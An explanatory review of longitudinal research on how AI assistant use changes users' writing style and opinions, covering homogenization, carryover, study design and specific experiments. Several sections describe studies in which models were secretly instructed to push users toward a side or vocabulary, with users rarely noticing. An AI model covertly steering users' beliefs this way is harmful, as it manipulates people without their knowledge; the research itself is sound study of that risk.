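# Longitudinal studies for detecting slow changes in the beliefs and writing of AI assistant users

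## What slow drift in users is

A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once, over days, months or years. Researchers have begun to run such studies on users of AI assistants, chatbots such as ChatGPT that generate text with a large language model (LLM). Many people now write and think with an assistant every working day, and a single conversation gives little idea of how a year of this affects them. Their writing and beliefs may slowly change, and they may also become more like one another.

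A hypothetical user, Ines, drafts all of a charity's grant reports with an assistant from January to December. In January her sentences are short and a little odd. By December they are longer and smoother, and the word "crucial" appears on most pages. The reports alone cannot show that Ines has changed, because the assistant wrote part of each one. Her charity may also have adopted a new house style, or perhaps everyone she reads has started to write this way. Better evidence would include pieces she wrote without the assistant, both before January and in December, and an estimate of how she would have written in December if she had never used it.

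### The text, the person and the group

A change in the assisted text is the easiest to find, but it is the weakest evidence about Ines herself. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, illustrate the difficulty with the word "delve". ChatGPT may have put the word in a document and the writer kept it, or the writer may have picked it up from reading a lot of ChatGPT's prose. To avoid this problem, they studied unscripted podcasts. They found a moderate rise in words that LLMs favour, but could not tell whether AI or ordinary language change caused it.

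To find out whether a person has changed, a researcher needs an unaided task, a writing or opinion task done without any assistant. An effect that persists in the unaided task is called carryover. Effects on the text and on the person can differ within one experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), some students used AI for an essay, and all the students wrote another without it a week later. The AI users' second essays showed no traces of AI text but kept part of the gain in quality.

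Drift is a gradual change in what a person believes or how they write, caused by repeated use of an assistant. An effect that is still present a few minutes after one session is not yet drift. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes gains that "carry over" to unassisted questions but avoids the word "learning", because the questions came straight after the task and participants did not have to apply the same skills to a new task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that immediate gains with help, transfer to new unaided work, and change over time each need a separate comparison.

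Homogenization means that people's texts or views become more alike, whether or not the average changes. It applies only to groups, so suppose Ines is one of five colleagues, and a researcher records the average sentence length, in words, of each colleague's unaided writing. The table shows the figures for January and two possible outcomes for December. The last column is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical writer is from the group's average.

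| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 20 | 4.2 |
| December, everyone shifts | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 23 | 4.2 |
| December, everyone converges | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 1.4 |

In the first December, all five write sentences three words longer and differ from one another exactly as much as before. In the second, the average is unchanged, so a researcher who compared only averages would report no change, although A has gained four words and E has lost four. Both kinds of change can also occur together. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), the heavily assisted essays moved away from the human ones and became more alike. One change can also outlast the other once the assistant is gone. In a small early experiment with 61 students, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024)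 found that the average boost to creativity disappeared on unaided days while the students' ideas stayed more alike.

None of these terms implies harm. Ines may have learned to write a clearer report. If a man gives up the belief that vaccines cause autism after months of asking an assistant about it, he has drifted towards the truth. If many people like him do the same, their views also homogenize. The evidence on skills is mixed. Contractor and Reyes's students did better on unaided work, though the gains faded for those who had let AI write for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did worse on their own after ten to fifteen minutes of help. A group's texts can also become less diverse in style while each text gets better, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) includes this possibility in its account of homogenization.

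Judging whether a drift is good or bad requires measuring something besides the drift itself, such as accuracy or quality. When people's values change, there may be no right answer to check against. For these changes, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes asking, among other things, whether the person endorses the change on reflection.

### Four courses over time

An effect of using an assistant can develop in several ways. Suppose that one session moves people's unaided answers on some 100-point opinion scale by 4 points, compared with where they would otherwise have been. The same 4 points could be the start of any of these:

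| Course | After session 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accumulates | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Reverses | 4 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

An effect fades when it depended on novelty. An effect stays level when people learn something once, such as a new fact, and retain it. An effect that accumulates is the simplest form of drift. An effect might reverse if users first adopt an assistant's phrasing, then learn to recognise and avoid it.

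People who test software changes have long dealt with this. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper, uses "novelty" for interest that wears off and "primacy" for engagement that grows as users adopt a feature. In one of its examples, a new start page cut page views by 5% in the first three days, but by the third week the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

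A one-session study gives only the first column of figures, which is the same in all four rows. It can also miss drift altogether, because an effect that accumulates may start too small to notice. A second measurement may not be enough. If researchers measure the reversing effect after the first session and again in month 4, just as it passes through zero, they will mistake it for one that has faded. Boscardin, Sebok-Syer and Pusic (2022) ask for at least three time points in *Statistical points and pitfalls*, a short guide to modelling growth, because two show the size of a change but not its shape.

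A single assistant's effects on its users can also follow different courses over time. In a four-week trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that the extra appeal of a warm, relationship-seeking model shrank from 11 points to 4, while the gap in self-disclosure between emotional and political conversations grew from 4 points to 9. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that where people turned for advice shifted early and the shift persisted, while their feeling of being understood by the AI kept growing. These outcomes concern people's relations with an assistant rather than their writing or politics, but there is no obvious reason to expect writing and politics to change more uniformly.

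### A simple model of a person's score

A small model makes it easier to say what a study has to pull apart. Whatever the measure is, a person's score on a given date is the sum of four parts:

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_t + g(m_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the score of person $i$ at date $t$, $a_i$ is that person's starting level, and $b_t$ is a trend that everyone shares. The effect of exposure, $g(m_{it})$, depends on how many months $m_{it}$ the person has used the assistant, and is zero for someone who has never used it. The last term, $\varepsilon_{it}$, is noise from things like an awkward topic, a bad night's sleep or luck. The four courses are four shapes of $g$. Sadeghi and colleagues use nearly the same model, but they give everyone the same starting level and split the effect of exposure into an immediate part and a part that users acquire over time.

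The model is crude because it gives everyone the same trend and the same response to exposure. Exposure can therefore move the average but cannot bring people closer together. Homogenization requires $g$ to differ from person to person, as it would for writers A and E above if the assistant pushed one up and the other down.

Within-person change is the difference between a person's later and earlier measurements. Subtracting Ines's January score from her December score removes her starting level, so it does not matter that she always wrote longer sentences than her colleagues. The difference still combines the shared trend, the effect of exposure and some noise. Averaging the changes of two hundred people like Ines removes most of the noise but not the trend, which pushes all their scores the same way.

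That trend is rarely zero. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that preferences shift with generation, stage of life and circumstances, with or without AI, so "no change" is the wrong baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares how users' preferences would shift under a given recommender with the "natural" shifts that would occur without its influence, and flags large differences for a closer look.

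### Telling the trend from the exposure

To measure how an assistant changes its users, a researcher must follow two groups over the same dates with the same tasks, one that uses the assistant and a control group that does not. The researcher must also have reason to think the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. The control group's change estimates the shared trend, and subtracting it from the users' change leaves the effect of using the assistant. For example, if the average length of sentences users write without the assistant goes from 20 words to 24 over the year, while the control group's goes from 20 to 22, the effect is 4 − 2 = 2 words.

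A study misses any effect that occurs before its first measurement. Suppose the researcher takes the first measurement a week late, when the users are already at 21 words and the control group is still at 20. The same subtraction now gives 3 − 2 = 1 word, which leaves out the growth during the first week. That may still be the figure the researcher wants.

A study without a group of non-users cannot separate the effects of using an assistant from other causes of change. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations with a chatbot. All three groups in the study came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful, which the paper attributes to repeated exposure. That is probably right, but everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, and the ratings would also have risen if participants had simply become more generous in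 answering the daily questionnaire.

The harder condition to meet is that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the assistant. People who choose to use an assistant differ from people who don't, and some of them may already have been changing. Random assignment addresses this by making the groups differ only by chance at the start, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

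More groups allow finer comparisons. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, work with doctors and others who take advice from a fixed algorithm; they place LLMs outside their formal scope but hold that the same ideas apply. Translated to writing, imagine four randomly assigned groups on the same day in December:

- People who have never used the assistant write sentences of 22 words.
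- People who open it for the first time that day produce 25.
- People who have used it all year, and still have it, produce 26.
- People who have used it all year, and must now work alone, write 24.

The immediate effect is 25 − 22 = 3 words. The habituation effect, which is what a year of practice adds to a first encounter, is 26 − 25 = 1 word. Together they make the global effect of 4 words, the only figure that a plain comparison of use with no use provides. If the immediate effect were 3 and the habituation effect −3, the global effect would be zero, and a researcher with only that figure might conclude that the assistant did nothing. The carryover, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, is 24 − 22 = 2 words. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes under repeated use.

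Even a good control group is exposed to AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) notes that AI-generated text can affect the language of people who merely encounter it. Any such effect on the control group becomes part of the shared trend, so subtracting that trend removes it. What remains is the effect of Ines's own use, beyond what she would have picked up from other people's use.

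Whether 2 words is a large difference depends on how much writers vary. Researchers therefore often report an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. With January's standard deviation of 4.2, a difference of 2 words gives a $d$ of just under 0.5. With the standard deviation of 1.4 from the December in which writers had converged, the same difference would give a $d$ of 1.4, so readers have to check which standard deviation was used. Contractor and Reyes use their control group's. Akbulut and colleagues use the variation left after their model accounts for stable differences between people, which is smaller and makes $d$ larger. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) sets out the versions of $d$ for comparisons between people and within them.

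Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. They call the effect statistically significant if the range excludes zero, but a significant effect can still be too small to matter.

Researchers use three kinds of study to measure drift. In a panel study, they measure the same people or accounts at several widely spaced times and let them use assistants as they like. In a diary study, they take many short measurements from each person, often daily, during ordinary life. In a randomised long-term study, they randomly assign people to different assistants, different amounts of use or no use, then follow them for days to months.

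## Evidence that writing becomes more alike, during and after assistance

Most of the evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike comes from text they wrote with its help. In 2023, Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the essays written with InstructGPT resembled one another more and varied less in wording and content.

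A year later, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories, and offered some of them one plot idea from GPT-4 or up to five. Raters judged the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more like one another. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports that similarity in that experiment rose by 10.7% with one idea and 8.9% with up to five. Software scores similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, then comparing the lists. Identical texts score 1, or 100 on Wan and Kalman's scale.

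Those percentages are easy to misread. In the regression results that Wan and Kalman reproduce, the scores rise by 0.87 and 0.72 points, from 90 out of 100 for unaided stories. That is a rise of about 1%, so the larger percentages must be calculated from a narrower base than the full score. It is more useful to compare the rise with the spread between writers. The 0.87-point rise is roughly half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect.

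*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the experiments available by May 2025. Of the 28 studies it included, only four measured the diversity of ideas, giving six effect sizes from 1,017 people. The pooled effect on diversity was g = −0.863 (95% confidence interval −1.328 to −0.398), where g is d corrected for small samples. Taken at face value, this is a large fall in diversity.

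The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The effect stayed negative whichever result Holzner and colleagues left out, but leaving out one outlier shrank it to −0.656. Two of the six effect sizes come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, so the pooled figure partly repeats their original finding. Holzner and colleagues used another of the four studies to compare people against AI working alone, but not to compare assisted with unassisted creativity, so that study's effect may concern text that no person helped to write. The results also differ far more than chance would explain. They estimate that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.56, so a setting with almost no loss of diversity would not be very surprising.

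Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed by far the largest body of text, more than 880,000 texts including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches, in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50% when the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, therefore fell by about 11–29%. By comparison, the variance of the five invented colleagues who converged by December fell by 89%.

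The rewriting mostly preserved meaning, with the original and new versions scoring above 0.95 for semantic similarity in 87% of cases. But it removed some of what makes writers recognisable, as programs that infer an author's personal characteristics from a text were on average six percentage points less accurate afterwards. The experiment is good evidence of what the models do to prose, but weaker evidence about assisted writers, because no writer could reject the changes.

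### How much of the text the AI supplies

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were chosen at random to have a chatbot, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. The 27 people who had the chatbot generate much of their text produced essays that were very similar to one another. The other 28 had it generate less than 40% of their text, or only asked it for information and advice, and their essays varied about as much as those of the people who wrote alone.

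The heavy users' essays were also more likely to be neutral, with the share that took no side 69% higher than in the control group. These writers found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

Participants were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not, but those who had it chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been the most likely to let it write the essay, and they might have written something neutral and forgettable without it. Comparing all 55 participants in one group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem, but it would combine heavy users with people who hardly used the chatbot.

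The same researchers addressed part of the objection using 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and the feedback to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. Self-selection cannot explain this difference, because the students and the models revised the same essays. But again, nobody chose which of the models' edits to keep.

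Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 people writing sales pitches for a digital camera. Participants with AI had to consult it at least once and could then use it freely. Most asked for a complete draft, and these first drafts were very similar, with many stories opening with some version of "I woke up in". Participants then edited their drafts. By measures based on meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts they submitted.

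Editing undid only some of the convergence, and the final AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unaided ones on 19 of 28 tests. The tests overlap heavily (seven measures, two tasks and two bonus schemes), so the 19 results are better read as one fairly consistent finding than as separate ones. In the story trial, the final assisted stories were hardly more alike in wording than the unaided ones, but they were still more alike in content and style. Counting only shared words would have missed this remaining convergence.

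One bonus scheme rewarded originality and the other rewarded technical quality. Among people writing pitches with AI, the originality bonus made the texts more diverse on six of seven measures. Among those writing stories with AI, the differences were mostly in the same direction but were not significant. In both groups, the texts remained less diverse than those written without AI. Most experiments pay people for finishing, which gives them little reason to stand out, so these experiments may overstate how much writing converges among people who compete for attention.

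In an exploratory analysis, the people who kept the most AI text also reported more experience writing with AI. If experience leads people to rely more on AI, single-session studies with ordinary participants understate how much long-term users' writing converges. But people who like relying on AI will also have used it more, and one session cannot separate the two explanations.

### When the ideas or the instructions vary

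Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's stories had converged because every plot idea came from the same prompt. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the plots averaged 91 out of 100 in similarity. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented people, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who likes comedy. Plots by different characters averaged 83.

They then repeated the story-writing experiment with plots drawn at random from this pool. They analysed stories by 97 people, about 32 in each of three groups, and found no drop in diversity. Similarity was 0.49 points lower than for unaided stories when writers had one idea and 0.36 points lower when they had up to five, but neither difference was significant.

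The study is too small to show that the effect is zero. Its 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −1.4 to +0.5 points for one idea and from −1.3 to +0.6 for five. They exclude rises in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's 0.87 and 0.72, the second only narrowly, but they do not exclude rises half that size. A further analysis of every pair of stories found the one-idea stories significantly more diverse than the unaided ones, but a more cautious test using one average per story did not. The evidence that varied ideas increase diversity is therefore still weak.

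Another gap in the design is that none of the 97 writers received ideas from the old, uniform prompt. The case that the ten characters caused the different result therefore depends on comparing two experiments with different writers and different versions of GPT-4. The explanation is plausible, and it matters for studies of real users because two assistants could help each writer equally well and still affect the group differently if one gives everybody the same suggestions.

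How AI assistance changes the similarity of texts also depends on the instructions people give and on which feature of the text researchers measure. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays under three prompts. GPT-5 then scored all the versions from 1 to 5 on five structural features. The table shows how the variance between essays changed.

| Feature | "Please improve" | Detailed instructions on the argument | "Rewrite in your own way" |
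|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Essays became more alike in their cohesion and less alike in the viewpoints they covered. The effect on depth of argument depended on the prompt. A vague request made the essays more alike in depth, while a request to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments made them less alike. A study that reported only one measure or one prompt could therefore have concluded either that essays became more alike or that they became less alike.

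The first row needs some caution. Before the rewriting, the least and most coherent thirds of the essays averaged 2.1 and 3.5 for logical links. After a simple request for improvement, they averaged 4.07 and 4.12. The model may have brought every essay to the same standard, but the numbers would be much the same if the scorer gave nearly all competent prose a 4. No student took part in the rewriting, so the table describes what the prompts do when someone accepts the whole result.

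Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates' essays did not converge when the students used AI. In the first of two sessions, students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write about it. Similarity within the group allowed to use AI was only 0.003 higher than in the control group, where it averaged 0.788. About 70% of the AI group used the tool, mostly for explanations. In the conversation logs, 56% of the group asked it to explain something and 29% had it draft text. This fits the happiness essays and the two trials by Jo and Raghavan, in which convergence occurred mainly among people who kept a lot of the AI's text.

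### Unaided work afterwards

If convergence comes mainly from text the AI supplies, it should largely disappear when people write alone. The best-known evidence that some of it remains is the small experiment by Liu and colleagues. All 61 students worked unaided on day 1, on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them, chosen at random, used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not.

On each day of the first week, students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object and unlimited time to propose new features for a product. The follow-up had only the listing task, with a sponge as the object. The table gives three measures of how alike the lists were, with the control group first and the ChatGPT group second. Higher numbers mean the lists were more alike on the first two measures, but less alike on the third, the spread.

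| Unusual uses | Similarity of meaning | Overlapping wording | Spread of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, unaided | 0.36 / 0.35 | 3.44 / 3.51 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 / 0.51 | 3.15 / 7.59 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Day 7, unaided | 0.33 / 0.36 | 2.76 / 3.74 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| Day 30, unaided | 0.33 / 0.39 | 1.45 / 2.34 | 0.39 / 0.32 |

While the students had ChatGPT, their ideas were clearly more alike than the control group's. The results from the unaided days, 7 and 30, are less clear. On day 30 the gap in similarity was 0.39 − 0.33 = 0.06, or 0.07 after allowing for the gap of −0.01 on day 1, which is about half the gap during assistance. The ChatGPT group's wording also overlapped more than the control group's on both unaided days. The spread of ideas was narrower on day 30 but not on day 7, although the paper describes the tendency as continuing on both days. In the product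 task, the day-7 gap in similarity was only 0.02.

It is also odd that the gap in similarity doubled between day 7 and day 30, after the assigned use of ChatGPT had ended, because an effect of five days' practice should hold steady or fade. The students may have kept using ChatGPT on their own, or the object in the day 30 task, a sponge, may have suited the sort of answer ChatGPT had suggested for other objects. The difference may also be noise, since the control group's similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's task. With only one task on day 30, it is impossible to distinguish a general habit from an effect specific to sponges.

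Liu and colleagues report a p-value of at most 0.001 for the day-30 difference, which means a difference at least this large would have a probability of at most 0.1% if there were no true effect. This p-value would exaggerate the evidence if the test treated every comparison between two texts as a separate observation, because the sample is 61 people regardless of how many ideas they wrote. For example, 30 students form 435 pairs, but each student appears in 29 of them, so one unusual student affects many pairs at once.

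With about 30 people in each group, an ordinary comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least around 0.7. A study of this size will usually miss a modest effect, and is likely to overestimate any effect it does find. Random assignment is still a major strength, and the result justifies a follow-up with more people and more tasks, but it cannot establish how much less diverse ChatGPT users become, or for how long.

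Contractor and Reyes studied more people and found no such convergence. The 204 unaided essays from their second session covered the same topics as the first session's essays but answered different questions. The estimated effect of earlier AI access on similarity was 0.000 (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to +0.03). Average similarity was 0.79 between essays answering the same question and 0.72 between essays answering different questions on the same topic, so the study rules out a convergence even half as large as that difference.

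The evidence on style is less settled. In their March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes reported that AI access led to longer essays with shorter sentences and simpler words, and that these changes partly persisted a week later. In the October version, the effects on length, readability and vocabulary are small and not significant. Because the results changed between two analyses of the same students, they are weak evidence of carryover.

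The two studies tested different things, so they do not really contradict each other. Liu and colleagues' students used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. Contractor and Reyes's students had it for at most 35 minutes and mostly used it as a tutor. A single session can show that carryover is not automatic, but it is unlikely to produce the kind of habit people might form over a year.

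More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so the experiment mostly compared habitual users who had one more session with habitual users who did not. If months of earlier use had already made all of these students write more alike, the experiment would still have found no difference between the groups.

### Speech

Anderson and colleagues turned to podcasts because unscripted speech avoids the problem of pasted text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) went further and tried to separate ChatGPT's influence from ordinary language change. The current version of their paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, and used a classifier trained on audio to remove conversations that sounded scripted.

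To find out which words ChatGPT uses unusually often, researchers had several GPT models polish human texts and counted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked first, and they then calculated the share of episodes each month in which someone said it.

The hard part was estimating what that share would have been without ChatGPT. There is no second world of podcasts without it, so Yakura and colleagues built a stand-in from other words, a technique called the synthetic control method. For "delve" it works like this:

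1. Remove words that ChatGPT uses noticeably more or less than people do, along with the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning. ChatGPT may have changed how often people say these.
2. From the words that remain, pick the 100 "donor" words whose frequency moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
3. Give each donor a weight, so that the weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
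4. Carry the same weighted average forward past the release, and compare it with how often people actually said "delve".

In symbols, the expected value for month $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j \, y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j = 1$$

where $y_{jt}$ is the logarithm of the share of episodes containing donor word $j$, and $w_j$ is that word's weight. Here the donor words, and not a control group, supply the estimate of the shared trend.

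In months 13 to 18 after the release, about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes contained "delve" than the donor words predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). To check that the method does not produce such gaps by itself, the researchers reran it with each of the 100 donor words in place of "delve". None departed as sharply from its own prediction.

The rise was 32% in education podcasts, which narrowly missed significance, and 31% in business podcasts. It was only 9% in a general sample, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Other words rose too. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their donors, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with various false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, the average trend of these words stayed flat, which is evidence against a change that was already under way.

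Later, "delve" fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in the general sample, so the result depends on the date of measurement. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer models had largely stopped overusing it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

The method assumes that speakers did not change their language in anticipation of the release, that the match before the release was close and stable, and that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words. Yakura and colleagues consider the last assumption the weakest, since ChatGPT could in principle affect all of language. If it did affect the donor words, the 44% measures how much more "delve" changed than they did. That would still be evidence of influence, but the total effect would be uncertain in size.

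The podcast data have two larger limits for studying drift. First, they don't include who used ChatGPT, so a host might have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from articles other people wrote with one, or from a guest. Second, they show changes across podcasts as a whole, not in any particular speaker.

The other limit is that a rise in a word's average use is weak evidence that people have become more alike. For example, if the share of episodes containing "delve" rises from 1% to 1.44%, the episodes differ slightly more from one another on this word, because almost all of them lacked it before. Showing homogenization in speech would require comparing the whole vocabulary of different speakers, before and after.

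Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change the words people use. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly told to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if it had used the synonym.

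Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. The figures were now 58% and 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is strong evidence that people pick up an AI's words without meaning to, and that they keep using them after a short distraction and with new pictures.

Results over three minutes are weak evidence about changes over months. The gap between the two figures shrank from 44 percentage points during the game to about 36 afterwards. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every three minutes, less than one point would remain after an hour. If the drop came from the change of pictures and not from forgetting, the gap might last much longer. The experiment is equally consistent with both possibilities. The participants were also still in the same session and describing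 pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so they had some reason to keep using the same words. Changing how one argues or builds a paragraph also takes more effort than saying "mug" instead of "cup".

A short-lived effect can still matter for months if it is renewed often. If someone talks to an assistant every morning, a preference that fades by evening could still shape much of what that person says at work. To distinguish daily renewal from lasting change, researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly, including after some days without the assistant.

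The evidence is strongest for assisted text, which becomes more alike when the AI supplies much of the wording or gives everyone similar ideas. The size of the effect varies with the prompt, the measure and the writer's own editing. It is reasonable to suspect that unaided writing also becomes more alike in a lasting way, but only one small study supports this, and nobody has yet ruled it out for people who have used an assistant for months. In speech, people copy a chatbot's words within minutes, and some words that ChatGPT uses especially often became more common in some kinds of podcast after its release. It is not yet known whether speakers have come to sound more like one another.

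## Evidence that assistants shift users' opinions

The claim that AI assistants change people's opinions can mean at least three things: a biased assistant may shift someone's views during one session, that shift may last for weeks, or ordinary use of ordinary assistants may bring a population's views closer together. Researchers have shown the one-session shift many times and have measured how long it lasts in a handful of studies, but they have barely tested whether populations converge.

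### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) was the first paper to show that autocomplete can change a writer's opinion as well as the text. Jakesch and colleagues randomly divided 1,506 people into three groups and asked them to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had a GPT-3 tool that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. For one of these two groups, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad.

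People were about twice as likely as the control group to argue their assistant's side, and their posts shifted toward that side by d = 0.5. This is weak evidence of what they believed, because the model had supplied some of the sentences, so the researchers also surveyed everyone after the writing task. Of the people who used the model favourable to social media, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical model shifted answers the other way by d = 0.19. Opinions therefore changed less than half as much as the posts did.

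Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and those who took less than 160 seconds did shift the most in their writing. But those who took four to six minutes still shifted by d = 0.34, and the average participant wrote 63% of their sentences without help.

The main weakness is that the researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions before the writing task. They worried that stating a view would commit people to it, so they asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand. The assistants shifted even these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. The comparison between groups is still valid because participants were randomly assigned, but the study can't show how far any one person's opinion moved.

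*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) filled this gap in the second of its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before they started.

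*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions moved users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, the effect size (Cohen's d) would be about 0.4. Reading the arguments as a list had a smaller effect, so the information alone does not explain the shift. Encountering the arguments while composing a sentence seems to matter too.

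Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. These people are not a random sample of writers, but prior agreement with the AI probably does not explain their shift. In the 2023 experiment, writers accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the model, so those who accepted none probably started out further from its position, which would tend to hide a shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position, while the control group did not. Because the experiment measured change within each person and had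 a control group, it is much better evidence than a single survey afterwards.

Few participants noticed the bias in the AI's suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This matters for similar studies because researchers usually rely on a debriefing to undo any effect they have had on participants' beliefs.

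In both papers, researchers deliberately biased the model and measured opinions in the same session. The results are strong evidence that a biased assistant can shift opinions, but they don't show how biased everyday assistants are or whether the shifts last.

### How a suggestion changes what someone writes

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens during such a session. In the study, 19 people wrote about social media with an opinionated autocomplete tool. Each person then watched a replay of their session, which an interviewer paused at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

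The interviews suggest three steps. First, a suggestion appears while the writer is still working out what to say, and it takes over their attention. One participant, a trained writer, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Second, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, mostly by asking whether they agree with it, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. Third, if they keep it, they reword it and add examples from their own life. By the end, the idea feels like theirs, and they feel in control because they could have deleted it at any time.

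One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Participants who rejected a suggestion often still wrote about its topic to argue against it.

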